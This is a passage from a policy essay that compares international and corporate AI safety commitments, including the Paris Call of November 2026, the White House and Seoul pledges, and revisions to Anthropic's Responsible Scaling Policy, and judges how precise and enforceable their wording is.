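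The ozone negotiators were also dealing with chemicals that only a few companies made, and governments could add up production, imports and exports in tonnes. Advanced AI also comes from a few companies, which should help. But the Council of Europe's treaty is about discrimination, privacy and fair procedures, which can't be measured in a common unit. A protocol could still track simpler things, such as whether a company had published an impact assessment before selling a system to employers.

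The comparison with ozone is least encouraging when it comes to industry. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It expected regulation at home, wanted its foreign rivals to face the same rules, and could hope to sell the substitutes. The US government then pushed for deep cuts. The strictest AI law, however, is European, while many of the leading developers are American, and the US government wanted companies left out of the convention. Those developers also have no substitute for advanced AI that would keep their customers. The EU does have one source of leverage similar to the ozone trade rules, because foreign companies must follow the AI Act to sell in its market.

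The AI convention is also harder to tighten than the Montreal Protocol. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption could tighten existing limits for everyone. An amendment to the AI convention needs every party's acceptance, so each government that joins because the text is flexible will gain a veto over making it stricter. A separate protocol would avoid this by binding only the parties that accept it, but it would probably not cover companies in the most reluctant countries.

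PACE hoped the Conference would gradually interpret the treaty more strictly and use reports and peer pressure to persuade governments to go along. This needs no amendment, and the European Court of Human Rights could also draw on the treaty when it rules on cases against Council of Europe members. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference, one for each of its member states, which would put it in a strong position to press for stricter interpretations. But the Conference has to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so any party can object to the EU having 27 votes.

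## The Paris Call of November 2026

The Council of Europe's negotiators loosened their AI treaty partly to keep reluctant governments in it. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a voluntary declaration on frontier models, came from a more willing group. French President Emmanuel Macron invited governments and companies to a meeting on 9 November 2026, and any that disliked the result could decline to sign. If reluctant parties are the main cause of vague wording, the Paris Call should be one of the firmest AI texts so far. A few of its promises are firmer than anything in the summit declarations, but it has no deadlines or thresholds, and developers can largely decide for themselves how much outside testing to allow.

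### From New York to the Élysée

The Paris Call followed an appeal that governments had made without companies. In mid-September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was contacting colleagues abroad about AI after a researcher at Anthropic publicly warned about the pace of development. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Støre argued that the authorities would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products.

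On 21 September, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reports 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, including the president of the European Commission. France was missing, as were the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and South Korea. *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* (Le Monde Informatique) cautioned that not signing the text did not necessarily mean opposing it.

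On 6 November, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that Macron had invited researchers, practitioners and companies to the Élysée presidential palace for the following Monday. About 50 people took part, in person or by video. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that they included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

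### Three lists of signatories

Official pages list different signatories. The earliest list is in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gave a different one the next day. Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026) described a third, from the Élysée's website.

| List | Date | States | Companies | Civil society groups |
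|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister of Canada | 9 November | 6: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | 10 | 4 |
| Government.nl | 10 November | 9: the same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | 9 | None listed |
| Élysée, according to Technomedia | 10 November | 12, including Kenya but not Japan or the United Kingdom | 10 | 7 |

The Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, which explains why the number of states grew but not why sources disagree about Britain and Japan. The Dutch page says both governments signed on 9 November, while Technomedia reported that they attended but were not on the Élysée's list. The Dutch page lists Japan but not the Japanese company Sakana AI, and the Canadian page lists Sakana AI but not Japan, so part of the difference may be a clerical mix-up. An outsider who wants to hold the British government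 to the Paris Call would first have to find out whether it signed.

The other nine companies are on both the Canadian and the Dutch lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and xAI, which had made safety pledges in Seoul in 2024, did not sign in Paris, and neither did the United States or China.

The official texts also differ by one word. The Dutch page and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian page does not. Canada posted its version about an hour before the Élysée, so its officials may have copied an earlier draft. The word is in the introduction and creates no duty.

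### The promises, clause by clause

The table applies the five-part test to the main promises. It leaves out the deadline because none of them has one.

| Subject | Owner | Act | Measure | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evaluation framework | "Policy makers, researchers and developers" together | Establish a framework | None | None |
| Publication of findings | "We" | Publish evaluation findings and create a public repository | "Non-sensitive" findings, with no rule on what is sensitive | None, though anyone can see what appears |
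| Safety standards | "We" | "Ensure strict compliance" with national standards | Whatever those standards require | National authorities and independent evaluators |
| Disclosure | Frontier developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | None | None |
| Outside testing | Frontier developers | "Support" independent evaluation | Whatever is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | None |
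| Shutdown mechanisms | Frontier developers | Build mechanisms that can stop a model | Operations "within their control" | None |
| Incident alerts | "We" | None that an outsider could identify | None | None |
| Whistleblower channels | Policy makers | Offer secure and confidential channels | None | None, though anyone can ask where the channel is |

The promise on safety standards looks strongest because it includes a checker, but it gives companies something to comply with only where national authorities have set or recognised standards. It adds little in the EU, where the AI Act already binds companies.

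Publication is hard to check because outsiders cannot tell whether a company that publishes nothing ran no evaluations or considered all its findings sensitive. The signatories also say only that the repository "could" include things like benchmarking tools and the results of stress tests.

The verbs matter most in the passages on developers. Developers "commit" to disclosure, to supporting outside evaluation and to building shutdown mechanisms, but they only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, for example through abliteration (editing a model so that it stops refusing requests).

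The declaration's most detailed list of safety practices comes after the words "recognize the importance". It covers continuous risk management, real-time monitoring of new capabilities, attempts by a company's own staff to make its models misbehave, and reporting lines that protect internal researchers. The sentence contains the word "must", but developers only recognise that these practices are important. They are then "committed to working on" a governance structure with independent oversight, which a company could work on for years without finishing.

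Governments likewise "commit" to whistleblower channels but only "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is liable for large-scale damage.

Incident alerts have the weakest wording, although Macron presented them as one of the meeting's three priorities. The signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" in general, but in the details they "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Paris Call does not require a developer whose model breaks into a hospital's network to tell anyone in particular.

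Three sentences assign promises only to developers (on disclosure and testing, shutdown, and governance), and one assigns a promise only to governments (on whistleblowers). None of the four names a company or an office. "Policy makers" is still specific enough to identify who is responsible in a group this small, since a journalist could ask each government for the address of its whistleblower channel. "Developers of frontier models" is less clear because the signatories did not define the term. Hugging Face, which mostly hosts models that others have built, and Synthesia, which makes video avatars, could both say that the term doesn't apply to them.

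The shutdown promise deserves some credit because it covers training and internal use, before the public has access to a model, and the four summit declarations contain nothing comparable. It excludes operations outside the developer's control, which is hard to avoid because nobody can switch off an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. The larger gap is that a developer has to build the mechanism but never has to use it. The signatories did not say what should trigger a shutdown, how quickly the mechanism should work or who would test it.

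### A firmer sentence on outside testing

Developers attached four qualifications to their promise to support independent evaluation. They will do so "where appropriate", in proportion to the risk, "as appropriate", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". The last may be the most limiting, since a company that gives evaluators little access now can cite that as its existing practice. Technomedia noted that the declaration leaves open whether an independent expert will be able to examine a model before its release.

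There is a reasonable case for proportionality, because a minor update to an image generator does not need a month of testing. But the developer judges what is proportionate, which makes this the weakest kind of hedge. A version that passes the five-part test could read:

> From 1 June 2027, each signatory company will give an evaluator chosen by the French government at least 20 working days of access to any new general-purpose AI model before releasing it. On the day of release, the French government will publish whether the evaluator had that access.

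This is still a modest promise. The company could release the model whatever the evaluator found.

Anthropic and OpenAI would bear most of the new burden, because they have the most advanced models among the signatories and would have to hold back each one for about a month after finishing it. France would have to pay for evaluators. Google, Meta and xAI, which did not sign, could release their models in the meantime.

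That competition complicates Underdal's theory that a group can agree on stricter rules without its most reluctant members. When the missing parties are direct competitors, a small group may be less able to accept expensive duties than a complete one. The Paris Call fits this fairly well. Its firmer promises are on whistleblower channels, which governments provide, and shutdown mechanisms, which developers have their own reasons to build. The developers' loosest promise is on testing, which could delay a product.

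### The same governments seven weeks earlier

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the full text of the September appeal, in which the leaders made three requests. They called on companies to develop safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks". They called on governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

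Five of the six governments on the Canadian list for the Paris Call, all but France, had signed the September text. In seven weeks, those five went from calling for mandatory testing to endorsing testing "where appropriate". The obvious difference is that the companies were now taking part in the negotiations and would have to carry out what they signed. It is also easier for a government to make firm demands when someone else has to meet them.

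The September text is less firm than it looks for the same reason. Its signatories asked companies to adopt mandatory testing, but only a government can make testing mandatory for an unwilling company, and none of the leaders promised to propose a law. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised the text as a call for mandatory testing and, accurately, "a possible international oversight body".

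Convening states when a model reaches a threshold is still the most promising idea in either text. It would tie a duty to an observable event, and the duty would be small, since governments would only have to meet. The leaders left out almost everything needed to make it work, including the thresholds, who would measure a model against them, and how long states should spend exploring the idea. But an institution with this job could have filled those gaps later.

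The Paris signatories knew about the proposal, because they cited the September call in their introduction as part of the groundwork for cooperation, but they included neither the institution nor any thresholds. Company resistance may be the reason. However, France had not signed the September text, and neither had Britain or Japan, which took part in the Paris meeting, so any of the three could have had its own objections. Only the drafts could show why the institution and thresholds were left out.

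The Paris Call gives limited support to the idea that small, willing groups write firmer commitments. It is much firmer than the New Delhi declaration, which 87 states endorsed. But the 27 governments and the EU that signed in Seoul set a date for their proposals on thresholds, while the smaller Paris group set no dates at all. The Paris signatories may also have wanted others to join, since they kept the text open and stricter terms would have made joining harder.

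### "Lacks teeth"

Stanciuc reported that the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a Paris think tank working on major AI risks, complained that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. She also pointed out that the agreement sets no shared limits on risk. In Canada, Nichols (2026) wrote in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how much they could achieve without the United States and China.

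CeSIA judges such texts by a demanding standard. *CV Segerie 2026*, by its executive director (Segerie, 2026), lists a campaign for binding international "red lines" as one of the group's three main areas of work. CeSIA had made a similar complaint about the New Delhi declaration in a newsletter titled *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"). "Chakras" was the summit's name for its seven themes.

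The criticism is fair, but enforcement is only part of the problem. Even a regulator with full powers would struggle to enforce most of the Paris Call, because it could not tell when a company was in breach. The whistleblower promise, however, could work reasonably well without penalties, because a government that offered no reporting channel would be easy to embarrass.

Macron's account of the meeting is the closest thing to a reply from the hosts. In a post on X that day, he wrote that France had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities: independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and responsibility for developers. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* gave a similar account.

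This is more than the signatories promised. Independent assessment depends on what developers find appropriate. On alerts, the signatories mostly recognised the value of doing better. "Everyone" is also an exaggeration, because the United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary took part. British officials had similarly made the Seoul promise on thresholds sound firmer than it was.

A better defence is that the Paris Call was a first step. The signatories described it as a "structured framework for cooperation", and a shared evaluation framework could supply the missing measures. But they did not say who would write that framework, and they set no date for another meeting.

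### After Paris

Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). This would bring the United States and China into the discussion, but getting both to agree would be difficult.

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to create a global framework for AI safety within a year, as Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026) reported. Unlike the Paris Call and the September appeal, his call sets a deadline, but he cannot impose it on governments. A year would also be fast by UN standards, since the 2025 talks on just a scientific panel and an annual dialogue took about six months.

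## Company pledges to the White House and at Seoul

Unlike the Paris Call, two earlier sets of pledges make clear which companies are answerable. Companies made the first to the White House in 2023 and the second at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Each company pledged only for its own conduct, but the companies mostly left out how much each had to do and who would check.

### Eight commitments, thirty questions

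Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

The July version covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company behind the leaders could sign it without having to do anything. In September, the White House changed the threshold to the signatory's own best model.

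Nobody was responsible for checking what the companies did, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked for themselves in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They turned 30 excerpts from the commitments into yes-or-no questions, or indicators, and scored 16 companies on each, for a total of 480 scores. Two researchers separately looked for evidence that each company had published about its own conduct, and gave a point if it showed that the company had done what the excerpt describes. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

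The seventh commitment, on risks to society, shows how much the researchers had to add. Companies "commit generally to" empowering their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advancing safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children and managing AI's risks proactively. Each company signed for itself, so it is clear who is responsible. But the sentence sets no measure or deadline and names no one to check compliance, and verbs like "advancing" could describe almost any activity. Wang and colleagues made one indicator from each of the first four items and none from the fifth.

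They then had to decide what would count as meeting each indicator. For the one on trust and safety teams, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had enough resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection passed, and OpenAI failed despite having the highest overall score.

The indicator on children was easier to satisfy. Meta got the point for working with two child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The White House had set no standard, so the researchers gave the point for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct worked against it.

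A company with a low score could fairly reply that it had interpreted the commitments differently. Meta, for example, says it kept the commitment to share information by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that a company shared with others beyond what it made public.

### What the scores measure

Companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI). Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

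| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities and other risks | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities and limits | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
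| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The paper gives two averages for model weights because it scores Palantir, a data analysis company, inconsistently. The abstract gives 17%, and the text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero. The results section gives 22.9%, which is the average if Palantir gets full marks, as it does in the detailed table.

The score is low even though this commitment is one of the more specific. Companies promised to limit access to the weights to people whose jobs require it and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. But they have good reasons not to describe their security in public, and only the sixth commitment required them to publish anything. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it scores zero, the same as a company with no security. Secrecy only partly excuses the low score, since at least one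 company published enough to pass each of the three indicators.

The highest score, by contrast, overstates compliance. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, so they passed the labelling indicators without doing anything. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

The scores also do not measure whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had good commercial reasons to do so anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Downs and colleagues raised the same doubt about compliance with treaties. All the evidence dates from before the end of 2024, so the scores do not cover what these companies have done since.

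Wang and colleagues make three recommendations:

- **Precision:** a commitment should state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had reached it.
- **Targeting:** governments should write commitments for particular companies, or for companies with a particular role in the industry. It made little sense to ask companies that mostly don't develop models to protect model weights.
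- **Public verification:** companies should report on what they have done, for example six months after signing.

The White House followed part of this advice in 2024, when the pledges it obtained against AI-generated sexual images gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their platforms. The recommendation on reporting is probably the most useful of the three. A company's report on itself would give outsiders claims to verify and could state what the company had changed since signing, though it would not be an independent check.

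### The Paris deadline

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are much more precise than the White House pledges. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

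The promise to publish specifies who must act, what they must do and by when. The measure of compliance is harder to judge because each company sets its own thresholds. The signatories accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but a company could still set a threshold so high that its models would never reach it. The signatories appointed no one to check compliance, and companies had only to explain how, "if at all", they involved outsiders in assessing their models and frameworks.

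A week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), which had been tracking the pledge, reported that most of the 16 companies had missed at least one part of it, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI. Four more companies had joined since Seoul, and 12 of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

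METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was about AI that runs on its devices. The six include all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out, and Mistral, a French company that missed a deadline set for a summit in Paris.

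Anyone can make such a list because the companies, unlike the governments in Seoul, firmly promised a document by a date. But the number of frameworks overstates the effect of the pledge. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, all before the pledge, so it can explain at most the other nine.

### How measurable the thresholds are

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes many of the promises in these frameworks as "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model reaches a certain level of capability, the company must take certain precautions. An outsider needs one measure to tell whether the model has reached that level and another to tell whether the precautions are good enough.

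METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 frameworks. Some are fairly exact. OpenAI's highest threshold for AI that improves itself includes a leap in ability like the one between its o1 and o3 models, made in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024 and sustained for several months. This gives a quantity and a baseline, although only OpenAI can see how fast its research is going. Microsoft's thresholds for biological weapons, by contrast, depend on whether a model gives someone a "meaningful uplift", a phrase that a company and its critics could argue about indefinitely.

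Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who work with SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, produced the most detailed assessment. Their 2025 paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scores the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for quantifying their capability thresholds. None scored above 10% for quantifying safeguards against misuse, such as by setting a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

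These scores look worse than they are because SaferAI chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach. A fairer standard is the companies' own best practice. A framework that combined the best practice on each criterion from all 12 would score 54%, three times the median. The median fell furthest short of the best practice in governance, where steps such as appointing a risk officer or hiring an auditor require no new science. The paper discloses a possible conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

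Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, but some companies may do more or less than they write. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a report on its tests, although it had promised in its framework to share such results. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its own framework, and recommends hiring independent reviewers to find out. When the paper appeared, G42 and Anthropic had already promised such reviews. Anthropic's reviews cover whether it followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

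Other companies rely more on internal checks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Nvidia wants an "independent committee" to approve its riskiest models, and gives its own AI ethics committee as an example. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI and considered the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies the weakest in design, though this was one analyst's judgement.

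Companies may also find vague wording more attractive as these frameworks acquire legal force. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, so breaking a precise promise could lead to a fine.

### What changed in later versions

The Seoul signatories expected their methods to change and promised to publish their reasons for any changes. The table tracks later versions of three companies' methods. It uses Stelling and colleagues' comparisons for xAI and Google DeepMind, and the company's own documents for Anthropic.

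| Company | Earlier version | Later version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside experts will test safeguards | xAI "may" show outside experts unredacted copies of its publications | Looser |
| xAI, same versions | xAI will notify law enforcement "immediately" | xAI "may notify" law enforcement | Looser |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | AI that speeds up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 | AI that speeds it up substantially compared with "historical rates" | Looser |
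| Google DeepMind, same versions | Names three councils that oversee decisions | "Appropriate governance function" | Owner removed |
| Google DeepMind, same versions | No clause on competitors | May justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors | Conditional on rivals |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals | Conditional on rivals |
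| Anthropic, same versions | No regular risk report | Public risk report every three to six months | Tighter |

xAI removed specific capability thresholds that had been in its draft, and Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. METR still counts xAI among the companies with thresholds, but quotes its framework as listing thresholds that xAI "may utilize".

Google DeepMind's later version had weaknesses, but it was the only one of the 12 frameworks to cover all four risk areas that SaferAI looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research.

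Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at either company. They accept that some changes may have corrected earlier mistakes, and that internal practice may not have changed. But the companies had promised in Seoul to give reasons, and this is one of the few promises in the text that anyone can check by comparing two versions of a framework.

The most significant trend is for companies to make their commitments conditional on what rivals do. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all had clauses that let them weigh their own risks against those from competitors. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so it might not apply once a rival has released a similar model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others go ahead with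 weaker safeguards.

Safety standards that companies define relative to one another can fall without anyone deciding to lower them. Suppose three companies each promise to be no riskier than the other two. If one releases a model with weak safeguards, the others can do the same and still keep their promises.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the best documented of these cases because the company publishes old versions and explains its changes. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

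The promise seems to have had some effect. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company put the stricter safeguards into use in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but a threshold is supposed to prompt this kind of work.

Anthropic's promise was never absolute. In October 2024, the company began allowing six months of improvements to accumulate before a full evaluation, up from three. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, it said it "might decide to lower" its own requirements if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

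Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, went much further in February 2026. The company separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the second list alone. It now promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes that it has a significant lead.
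- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments of their own. It will then delay as needed until it can match them.

Neither promise applies if even one close competitor is careless, which may well be the most likely situation. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation it is in.

Anthropic defines "highly capable" fairly exactly by the standards of these frameworks. For now, it means a model that could produce two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. Anthropic kept a measurable threshold but made the duty it triggers depend on its competitors.

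Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. By the time longer laboratory studies ended, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had been slow to act on AI safety. Third, a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

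Competition and the disadvantages of acting alone explain the loss of the pause better than ambiguity does. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also says that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. The uncertainty mainly made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

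Critics saw a broken promise, and according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some outsiders concluded that company safety commitments are worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence written from inside the company, argues that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if other developers did not make similar commitments. It concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

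Both sides have a point, because the exit was in the text but the pause had been the policy's best-known feature. In the Seoul pledge, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and they made no exception for careless rivals. Anthropic can answer that the pledge lets companies change their methods if they explain why, which it did at length. But adding a condition to the central promise is different from changing a method.

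### Firmer reports and softer goals

In the same revision, Anthropic took on several duties that are easier to check. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it starts using a significantly riskier model internally, it must publicly discuss that model within 30 days of determining that the policy covers it. If Anthropic removes important details from a report covering a highly capable model, at least one outside reviewer must see the fuller version and comment publicly. The reviewer may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, which used the previous version of Anthropic's policy, all 12 companies scored zero on whether they promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

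Anthropic also began publishing a "roadmap" of safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal set in February 2026 with a target date of 1 January 2027. The company would develop its own method for finding ways around its filters on chemical and biological weapons, and the method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. In October, Anthropic reported that it had reached the goal early, after comparing its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September.

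This goal has an owner, an act, a measure and a deadline, and lacks only an outside checker. But Anthropic says its roadmap goals are "not hard commitments". Its old promise to pause imposed a stronger duty, though one that depended on thresholds the company found hard to apply. Because a company can choose goals it expects to reach, roadmap goals are better evidence of steady work than of what Anthropic would give up.

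By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. It published a marked-up comparison with each new version, so outsiders can easily see every change.

The pause returned in another form on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates and that its shares rose on the news.

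Anthropic thus did something close to what it had stopped promising nine months earlier, although the original promise was about training models and the new pause is about releasing them. It did not issue a new version of its policy with the pause, and the version that took effect in July was still current on 2 December. Amodei announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposes principles for AI legislation, which could bind Anthropic's competitors too.

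## Tests of firm wording, known thresholds and public review

When a company or government keeps a precise promise, the precision may have had little to do with it. Negotiators tend to use firm wording for things the parties find easy and to add "where appropriate" to things they find hard, so compliance records can't separate the effect of the wording from the difficulty of the task. To separate them, researchers need either a text whose drafters chose between "shall" and "may" almost by accident, or a laboratory experiment in which they can set the rules. They have found such a text in human rights and have designed such experiments to study climate talks.

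### An agreement that governments barely negotiated

Linos and Pegram (2016) studied the Paris Principles in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*. The Principles describe how a country should design a national human rights institution, an independent public agency that promotes human rights at home, for example by investigating abuses and advising on laws.

The Principles came out of a three-day workshop in Paris in October 1991. According to the United Nations report on the meeting, its purpose was to let agencies describe their work and exchange experience. Hardly anyone expected a formal text, so many governments stayed away. Fifty people from 35 countries came, most of them from human rights agencies, campaign groups and international bodies. They spent two days explaining how their institutions worked. On the third day, the plenary received a draft by four participants,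 from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, and adopted it without debate. The UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged two years later, and some observers suspect that many delegations did not know what they were endorsing.

The drafters mostly had in mind a commission, a body with several members that advises on legislation. They knew little about Latin American ombudsmen, single officials who investigate complaints from individuals. "We didn't have Google," an Australian participant's assistant told Pegram. The drafters used "may" for some typical ombudsman powers and omitted others because of this unfamiliarity, not because governments had fought over them.

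Linos and Pegram examined 22 safeguards that can strengthen a national human rights agency. The UN General Assembly's *Principles relating to the Status of National Institutions* (1993) recommend eight of them firmly, meaning precisely and without options or conditions. They recommend nine flexibly and leave out five. For example, the Principles state that an institution "shall be given as broad a mandate as possible", but only that it "may" have the power to hear complaints. A second scholar sorted the safeguards separately and put 21 of the 22 in the same categories. Law students then recorded which safeguards each of 107 countries had given its agency at its creation.

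The firm provisions seem to have been no easier than the flexible ones. Agencies that existed before the meeting had, on average, 63% of the safeguards that later got firm wording and 64% of those that got flexible wording. The minutes show about as much controversy over one group as the other, and experts rated the two groups equally hard to implement.

### "Shall" and "may" in 107 countries

The main comparison covers the 71 countries that set up agencies after the meeting. It uses country fixed effects, which here means comparing how often each country adopts firmly worded safeguards with how often the same country adopts others. Being a rich democracy may lead a country to adopt more safeguards of every kind, but it does not explain why the country would adopt the firmly worded ones more often.

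New agencies were much more likely to have the safeguards that the Principles firmly recommended. In a version of the analysis that instead controls for wealth, democracy and other country characteristics, the chance was 74% for a firmly recommended safeguard and 55% for one that the Principles did not mention. Safeguards recommended in flexible wording were no more likely to appear than unmentioned ones. Linos and Pegram's summary for the political science site Good Authority describes an increase "from 55 percent to 74 percent", which is the gap between two kinds of provision after 1991, though it is easy to misread as a change over time. The gap was widest in authoritarian states, at 81% against 42%.

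Linos and Pegram also compared agencies from before and after the meeting. The table shows the chance that an agency had each kind of safeguard.

| Countries | Firm: before | Firm: after | Flexible: before | Flexible: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | 78% | 65% | 58% |
| Democracies | 65% | 76% | 65% | 64% |
| Authoritarian states | 65% | 81% | 64% | 44% |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who accepts a loose clause as a first step. Linos and Pegram suggest that authoritarian governments wanted credit for having an agency but feared a powerful one, so they adopted what the text plainly required and cut back on the rest. If so, a flexible clause can do harm when it appears beside firm ones. But this part of the evidence is weaker because it compares different countries before and after, and only 30 of them were authoritarian.

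### Chile's missing power to hear complaints

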